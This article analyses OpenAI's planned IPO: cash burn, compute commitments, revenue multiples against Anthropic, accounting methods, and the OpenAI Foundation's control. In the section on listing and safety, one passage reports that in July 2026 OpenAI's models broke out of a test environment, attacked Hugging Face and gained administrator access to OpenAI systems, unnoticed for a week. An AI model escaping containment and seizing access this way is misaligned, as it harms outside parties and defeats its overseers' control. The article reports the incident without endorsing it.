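The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than the $25 billion it forecast in February. It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the new forecast leaves about $41 billion for the other three, or nearly $14 billion a quarter. That is more than the adjusted operating loss in either of the quarters for which there are figures. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, names computing contracts and hardware development as the main causes. OpenAI is working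 on its own AI chip and a consumer device.

Some of the increase may be due to timing. In July Rolfes put the company's projected burn at about $27 billion in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027, or $90 billion over the two years. OpenAI now expects $45 billion and $40 billion, or $85 billion. If both forecasts measure the same thing, OpenAI has brought spending forward without adding to it. But the lower figure for 2027 also depends on revenue tripling.

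OpenAI is not about to run out of money. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, while 杨 puts its cash at more than $100 billion at the end of September. The larger figure may include investments as well as cash. If OpenAI used $40 billion a year, $100 billion would last two and a half years.

OpenAI will probably need more before 2030, though. A July presentation projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Free cash flow is the cash a business generates after paying for equipment and buildings. If OpenAI uses $45 billion of that $278 billion this year, it would still need $233 billion through 2030, so it would have to raise another $100 billion to $130 billion from investors or lenders. A $60 billion IPO would cover about half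 of that additional amount.

If OpenAI sold more shares after its IPO, the IPO's buyers would own a smaller percentage of the company. How much smaller would depend on the share price at the time. If OpenAI raised $130 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, the new investors would own about 9% of the company, compared with about 21% at a $500 billion valuation. OpenAI could borrow instead, but it has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, according to Dina.

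### $1.4 trillion, $1.15 trillion or $600 billion?

Most of OpenAI's future spending is on computing power, and the totals in circulation measure different things.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Autumn 2025 | Infrastructure commitments |
| about $600 billion | February 2026 | Planned spending on computing through 2030 |
| $1.15 trillion | April 2026 | Multi-year deals with seven suppliers |
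| $750 billion | July 2026 | Infrastructure budget through 2030 |
| $856 billion | July 2026 | Computing power and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

The $1.15 trillion figure comes from Rolfes, who lists $350 billion for Broadcom, $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $138 billion for Amazon, $100 billion for Nvidia, $90 billion for AMD and $22.4 billion for CoreWeave. These add up to $1.25 trillion, not $1.15 trillion, probably because he added a recent $100 billion increase in Amazon's deal to the list but didn't update the total.

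The $600 billion total that OpenAI gave investors in February stops at 2030, whereas a sum of contracts can run well past that year. Rolfes drew on an earlier tally of $1.15 trillion in OpenAI hardware spending from 2025 to 2035. Spread evenly, that is a little over $100 billion a year, compared with about $120 billion a year for the $600 billion. So OpenAI may not have been planning to spend any more slowly when it gave investors the smaller total.

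*OpenAI flambe* (Rochefort, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI had raised its infrastructure budget through 2030 by 25%, to $750 billion. The $856 billion comes from the July presentation, which OpenAI prepared for a computing deal. Stan warns that this figure may cover more kinds of spending than the $600 billion did.

The same presentation put the cash shortfall at $278 billion, down from about $305 billion in May, even though planned spending had risen. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction. If a partner borrows to build a data center and OpenAI rents it, OpenAI still has to pay, but later. OpenAI had also raised its 2030 revenue forecast to $350 billion, from a target of just over $280 billion in February.

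The important question for a buyer is how much of its commitments OpenAI could cancel, and outsiders can't answer it without seeing the contracts. In April Rolfes wrote that the commitments "do not flex downward" while revenue does. By July he called them "staged" and warned readers not to confuse them with annual spending.

If OpenAI takes in $105 billion in 2027 and burns $40 billion, it will spend about $145 billion. Its contract with Oracle alone requires it to pay $60 billion a year from 2027, according to Rolfes. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and OpenAI could cut none of that spending, it would burn $95 billion and use up most of its cash in a year. That is a worst case, since serving fewer customers costs less, but the shortfall would be a serious problem even if OpenAI could cancel a third of its spending.

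Like OpenAI, Anthropic now depends on continued fast growth, with roughly $800 billion of computing commitments in its S-1. It looked much safer in this respect in April, when Rolfes estimated that its obligations were one-twelfth of OpenAI's.

### What multiple of revenue are investors paying?

Investors often assess the price of an unprofitable company by dividing its valuation by its annual revenue. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is 25 times its annualized revenue of $50 billion.

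OpenAI and Anthropic are valued at almost the same multiple of their annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. With its shares about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, it was worth roughly $2.2 trillion, or 32 times revenue. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue comes to $40 billion a year, which gives a multiple of 31. OpenAI looks cheaper on its latest run rate, but that compares its most recent revenue with Anthropic's average for the summer.

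Anthropic's multiple is also an unstable benchmark. It was 22 at the offer price, and the $1.4 trillion valuation Dina cites from the start of December would make it 21. Applied to OpenAI's run rate, a multiple of 21 gives a valuation of about $1 trillion, and a multiple of 32 gives $1.6 trillion. OpenAI's valuation therefore depends in large part on Anthropic's share price on the day OpenAI prices its shares.

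It isn't obvious that OpenAI deserves the same multiple, because its business loses far more money:

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | -109% | 15% |
| Operating loss, including stock pay | $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.35 | 3 cents |

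Anthropic's figures are also more reliable because they come from its public filing. 杨 adds that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $2.6 billion in the quarter. But its costs may rise a lot. Mills (2026) cautions in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that Anthropic's reported second-quarter profit came largely before a series of expensive computing deals began.

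### Gross and net revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. In Mills's example, a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (gross accounting). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (net accounting). US accounting rules allow either method, depending on factors such as who controls the customer relationship.

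The choice between gross and net accounting doesn't affect profit. If the provider keeps $16 of a $100 sale, the seller has $84 left under either method. So gross accounting can make Anthropic look larger than OpenAI, but it can't explain the difference in their losses.

The size of the adjustment is less clear. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of the sales made through them, and those sales were half of its revenue last year, according to a Reuters analysis cited in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Subtracting these payments would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8%. Rolfes tried a deduction of 30%, and an OpenAI executive's memo in April implied 27%. The 8% looks more credible because it is based on Anthropic's actual payments, though the proportion of sales made through partners may have changed since last year.

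Converting OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's method requires a much larger adjustment than the reverse. In September investors heard that OpenAI's run rate was approaching $70 billion, and in October that it was almost $50 billion. The figures differ because OpenAI had calculated the higher one using Anthropic's method, so that investors could compare the two companies directly. The difference of roughly $20 billion suggests that OpenAI's partners keep a large part of what customers pay them for its models.

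| Revenue basis | OpenAI's multiple at $1.25 trillion | Anthropic's multiple at $2.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| As each company reports it | 25 | 32 |
| Both gross | 18 | 32 |
| Both net, 8% off Anthropic's revenue | 25 | 35 |
| Both net, 30% off Anthropic's revenue | 25 | 46 |

OpenAI looks cheaper by every measure, although the table again compares its latest run rate with Anthropic's summer average. The gross figure is useful for comparing how much customers spend on each company's models, but it is a poor basis for a share price because OpenAI's shareholders have no claim on the $20 billion that partners keep.

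### The $49 billion that OpenAI has since reached

In July Rolfes calculated how much revenue OpenAI would need to justify the $1 trillion valuation that Altman insisted on. OpenAI's annualized revenue was then about $25 billion, so its $852 billion valuation was 34.1 times revenue, compared with 20.5 times for Anthropic. To be worth $1 trillion at Anthropic's multiple, OpenAI would need annualized revenue of about $49 billion. Rolfes thought it might take 12 to 18 months to reach that.

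It took less than three. At Anthropic's July multiple, a run rate of $50 billion values OpenAI at $1.025 trillion. By that test, OpenAI can now justify a $1 trillion valuation even without Anthropic's current multiple, which is higher.

Yet investors have paid a lower multiple of OpenAI's run rate as the company has grown. The multiple fell from 34 to 25 because the run rate doubled between July and September, while the valuation rose by only 47% from March to the autumn. Multiples normally fall when investors expect a company's growth to slow. Rolfes also tried a multiple of 15, which he considers suitable for a mature platform. At that multiple, OpenAI would be worth $750 billion today and would need a run rate of $67 billion to reach $1 trillion.

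His other measure is less useful. He scores AI companies on business quality from 0 to 10, giving OpenAI 4.53 and Anthropic 8.20, and then divides each company's valuation by its score. The result is $188 billion per point for OpenAI and $118 billion for Anthropic, so he concludes that OpenAI was about 60% more expensive. But the score doesn't account for company size. The software company Databricks costs $15 billion per point largely because it is a much smaller business.

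### $122 billion in March, $11 billion in the autumn

The funding rounds are better evidence of demand than any multiple, because investors put their own money in. Friar said the $122 billion round in March was oversubscribed and drew more than 25 investors, according to The Next Web. They included Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing power and chips to OpenAI and so had reasons to invest besides the expected return.

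The autumn round went badly. OpenAI first sought about $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, then cut this to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It gave investors until Friday 30 October to commit, and some of them reduced their allocations, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). It had secured about $11 billion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue in the lead, and planned to approach wealthy individuals and family offices next. In early December the round was still open. (Reports conflict on whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, but this changes the valuation by less than 2%.)

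OpenAI thus found buyers for $122 billion of shares at one price and for less than a tenth of that at a price 47% higher. This doesn't show how much it could have sold at a $1 trillion valuation, the one that matters for the IPO. The deadline also fell on a day when AI stocks dropped sharply, and some investors may already have owned as much OpenAI as they wanted.

Demand in an IPO could be stronger, because many funds can hold only a limited amount of private stock and all prefer shares they can sell. But $11 billion is less than a fifth of a $60 billion offering. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improved quickly, Dina reports. One investor who had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic said, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another." OpenAI's private valuation is now more than 40% below Anthropic's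 market value.

### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists can point out that OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in a year and that its losses are growing more slowly than its sales. The adjusted operating loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. Serving customers cost 57 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025, down from 72 cents in 2024. Without research and development, the operating loss in 2025 would have been only $1.7 billion.

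But OpenAI can't stop doing research. If one disappointing model was enough to stall its growth, it would soon lose customers to Anthropic and Google if it stopped releasing new models. Profit before research costs therefore measures how much OpenAI can afford to spend on staying competitive, and shareholders can't expect to receive much of it.

Business customers are the strongest part of the optimists' case. OpenAI told Forlini that its run rate from them doubled in the third quarter, and they now supply most of its revenue. That growth undercuts an early backer's complaint to the Financial Times in April, reported by The Next Web, that OpenAI was "deeply unfocused" for pursuing business customers and coding when it had ChatGPT. Sceptics can reply that OpenAI won some of this business by cutting prices, and that Anthropic is still well ahead.

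Advertising is much less proven. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing, so even a few dollars a year from each would matter. It began showing ads in early 2026, and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August they were bringing in $1 billion a year. That is fast growth, but only 2% of the run rate, or less than a dollar per user. At $20 a user, advertising would bring in $24 billion, more than 40% of the gap between $50 billion and $105 billion.

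OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft should also help. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a total of $38 billion through 2030, according to Rolfes. Once it reaches that limit, OpenAI keeps more of each additional dollar of revenue.

The sceptics' best argument is that OpenAI has large commitments and no secure lead over its competitors. In April, Jai Das, president of the venture capital firm Sapphire Ventures, called OpenAI "the Netscape of AI", after the browser company that dominated the early web until Microsoft overtook it. Das had invested in neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. His comparison looked exaggerated in September, when revenue was growing rapidly, but is easier to take seriously now that growth has stalled and Google's latest model is gaining users.

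A buyer can test these arguments by working backwards from 2030. Suppose the buyer wants a return of 15% a year for four years, and OpenAI issues 10% more shares in that time. If the buyer invests at a valuation of $1 trillion, OpenAI would have to be worth about $1.9 trillion in 2030. At a starting valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would have to be worth about $2.4 trillion. The table assumes OpenAI keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit.

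| Revenue in 2030 | Profit | Price as a multiple of profit, bought at $1 trillion | Bought at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350 billion (OpenAI's projection) | $70 billion | 27 | 34 |
| $175 billion | $35 billion | 55 | 69 |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | 96 | 120 |

If OpenAI meets its projection, the multiples in the first row are plausible for a company still growing quickly. If it gets only halfway, the buyer needs investors in 2030 to be about as optimistic as they are today, even though revenue would have grown fivefold in four years. Whether OpenAI meets its projection matters much more than whether the buyer invests at a valuation of $1 trillion or $1.25 trillion.

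The assumed profit may also be too generous, since Rolfes expects OpenAI only to break even around that year.

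## Who would control OpenAI after a listing?

Investors who buy OpenAI shares in an IPO will own part of its future profits, but under the current rules they won't elect the board. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### The Foundation's special shares

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that arm into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of other people the company affects. OpenAI's stated benefit is the nonprofit's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits.

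The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint directors as long as it holds those shares. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or issue more Class N shares.

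A two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the change. But shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements.

The table shows how an IPO might change OpenAI's ownership. The October 2025 figures come from OpenAI. The others are estimates that assume the Foundation and Microsoft bought no new shares and leave out the small autumn funding round.

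| Owner | October 2025 | After the March 2026 round | After a $60 billion IPO at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23% | 22% |
| Employees and other investors at the time | 47% | 40% | 38% |
| Buyers in the March round | | 14% | 13% |
| IPO buyers | | | 6% |

If every share carries one vote, the Foundation and Microsoft together could block the removal of any director. If only the Foundation objected, holders of about 84% of the remaining shares would have to vote for removal to reach the two-thirds needed.

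Delaware law normally also gives shareholders a vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter. Public shareholders could therefore help block a sale of OpenAI, but they couldn't force one against the Foundation's wishes.

### Microsoft's stake and the Foundation's warrant

Microsoft has no right to appoint directors under these terms. A post on bubbles.town about the company's accounts put its stake at about 27% on 31 March 2026, though that figure may not reflect the funding round OpenAI completed that day.

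Microsoft also has influence through its contracts with OpenAI, and an IPO buyer would have no comparable leverage. Under the October 2025 deal, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025). It gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

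The Foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The higher the price at the end, the more shares it gets, but OpenAI hasn't published the formula. A listing at $1 trillion would put the share price at about 1.6 times its October 2025 level, so the price would have to rise roughly another sixfold before the Foundation received any shares. The warrant is therefore unlikely to dilute IPO buyers soon.

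Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed over caution. That is possible, but rushing out one model in 2027 would do little for the share price in 2040. The Foundation's ordinary shares, worth close to $200 billion, give it a more immediate reason to want the company to grow.

### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because they supervise charities in their states. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed the plan under pressure from both offices. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out Delaware's terms.

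Under the most unusual term, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". A safety committee of the Foundation's board can also halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. If the committee blocked a model that would have earned $10 billion, the directors could not cite shareholders' losses as a reason to object.

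Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's compliance in September:

| Undertaking | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints all directors | In force |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | In the charter, but the scope of "safety and security" is unclear |
| The safety committee can halt a release | The committee had formally requested two delays |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026 | No appointment yet |
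| OpenAI Group publishes a yearly report on its progress towards the mission | No report yet; the first was nearly due |
| The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or weaker Class N rights | No known change that would require notice |

An ordinary sale of new shares would probably not trigger the 21-day notice, but changing the Class N rights as part of the IPO would. Delaware also requires advance notice of significant governance changes. Notice alone doesn't give either attorney general a veto, though either could go to court. The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares, and with them its control.

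The biggest weakness in this arrangement is that nearly the same people sit on both boards, so most of the Foundation's directors are judging themselves when they decide whether to replace OpenAI Group's directors. The main exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings without a vote. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

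Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Kolter later testified that the safety committee had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for more information, which is some evidence against Weissman's view. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back. Outsiders don't know how long the delays were or what they cost, so they can't tell whether the committee has ever overruled the company on something important.

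Formal power also has limits. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, but he returned within days after employees threatened to quit and investors pressed for his reinstatement, though neither group had a vote on the board.

### What a public S-1 could settle

OpenAI's current certificate of incorporation is public. It authorizes up to 17.87 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. These are limits, so they don't show how many shares exist. Companies usually adopt a new certificate when they list, and only the S-1 would show what OpenAI's will contain.

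An investor should first check whether the Class N powers survive the IPO and what votes the public shares carry. The California memorandum has an exception for Class B shares issued in acquisitions, which could be read to mean that Class B has some vote on directors, but it doesn't explain what that vote would be.

In the S-1, OpenAI would also have to name every holder of more than 5% of the shares, describe its directors' business dealings with the company and include its important contracts, though it could black out some terms. The filing could therefore reveal the warrant's terms and the contract that gives the safety committee its approval rights. That contract may also define "safety and security", the issues on which directors must consider only OpenAI's mission. They can consider profit in every other decision. Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for not explicitly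 covering lobbying.

OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies give the federal government a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't said whether its contribution would come from new shares or existing ones, including the Foundation's. A 5% stake would be nearly as large as the combined stake of all the IPO buyers.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, asked a federal court in California to undo its for-profit status, remove Altman from the board and award hundreds of billions of dollars in damages. If he had won, the ruling might have prevented an IPO.

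On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The time limit for suing was three years, Fortune (2026) reports.

The verdict against Musk removed an obstacle to the IPO but didn't endorse OpenAI's restructuring. The jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or whether Musk had acted in bad faith, as OpenAI argued, by trying to hire its staff for a rival business (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

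Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, 2026) and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). His lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). It is unconfirmed whether they have since filed it. The judge suggested that the appeal would be hard to win, and even a victory would probably only send the case back for more proceedings.

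Musk's separate antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still a possible risk. In July he won an order that could lead the court to consider them, though the judge has been skeptical (Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*).

### Would a listing weaken attention to safety?

One worry is that publishing quarterly results would make it harder for OpenAI to delay a model for safety. OpenAI's forecast of about $105 billion in revenue for 2027 requires growth of roughly 12% a month. If growth stopped for six weeks at the start of the year because a model needed more testing, then resumed at the same pace, revenue for the year would be about $15 billion lower. This is an extreme example, since sales can grow between model releases. OpenAI's private investors already see its quarterly figures, which tend to leak, so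 a listing would add less pressure than at a company that had kept its results secret.

Employees might also become more reluctant to support a delay if it could immediately reduce their savings. But most of them already have a lot of money in OpenAI shares, which they can now sell only when the company allows it. After a listing and the end of the lockup, they could sell more freely, which would make it easier to resign over a safety dispute.

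A listing would make it much easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balance profit and mission. Delaware's law on public benefit corporations normally requires the people suing to own at least 2% of the company, a stake worth about $25 billion at OpenAI's latest private valuation. Once a company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough. Shareholders could also sue if they thought OpenAI was neglecting its mission. Directors would have a strong defense against a suit over profits lost to a safety decision, because the charter forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests in such decisions.

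The best argument that a listing could help safety is that OpenAI would have to disclose more. It would publish audited accounts, describe its main risks in the S-1 and face lawsuits from people who bought shares if the S-1 was misleading. Listed companies must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material.

That rule might have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and realized it only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A listing might have led to faster disclosure once OpenAI knew, but it would not have helped the company notice sooner. OpenAI was also private at the time, so staying private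 does not guarantee caution.

Disclosure has other limits. Auditors check a company's accounts, not its safety tests. A long list of risk factors protects a company from lawsuits but doesn't reduce the risks. Liability can also lead a company to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a safety framework, and breaching it could bring penalties under California law. Not For Private Gain found that this framework left out several commitments in OpenAI's older voluntary one, including a commitment to stop further development when a model reaches critical capabilities.

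The board's existing duty to the mission is another safeguard, though not a benefit of listing. If the duty survives the IPO, it could limit the harm from shareholder pressure.

### Brockman's memo and Anthropic's delay

On 3 December 2026 Brockman told staff that OpenAI's main measure would be "time-discounted revenue", according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. This means revenue counts for more the sooner it arrives. He told staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and to plan six months ahead instead of two years.

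Constantin gives no discount rate, but the measure could discourage delays. At a rate of 50% a year, for example, $1 billion of revenue in six months counts as about $816 million today, while the same amount in two years counts as $444 million. At that rate, three more months of safety testing would lower a product's score by about 10%, even if it eventually earned just as much.

Brockman linked the change to the IPO, writing that as a public company OpenAI would have "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics". This is good evidence that preparing for a listing can change a company's priorities before the public owns any shares. But OpenAI had other reasons to focus on revenue, since its sales were below target and it was struggling to raise money. The memo also kept long-term bets such as drug development, and reportedly included an instruction for staff to resist pressures that hinder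 the mission, which Constantin doesn't mention. The memo doesn't show that OpenAI has cut safety work or released a model too early.

A newly listed AI company can still choose to slow down, however, and investors don't necessarily punish it. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's shares rose over the following days, although index funds were also buying them.

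OpenAI might not be able to delay as easily as Anthropic did. Anthropic had just raised $93.5 billion, it loses much less money than OpenAI, and its founders hold special shares that protect them from other shareholders. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have chosen a longer delay, or none, if it had stayed private. OpenAI slowed some training in August while it was still unlisted.

Better evidence would come from comparing how often and for how long OpenAI's safety committee delays models before and after the IPO. OpenAI could publish those figures in the annual report it promised the attorneys general.
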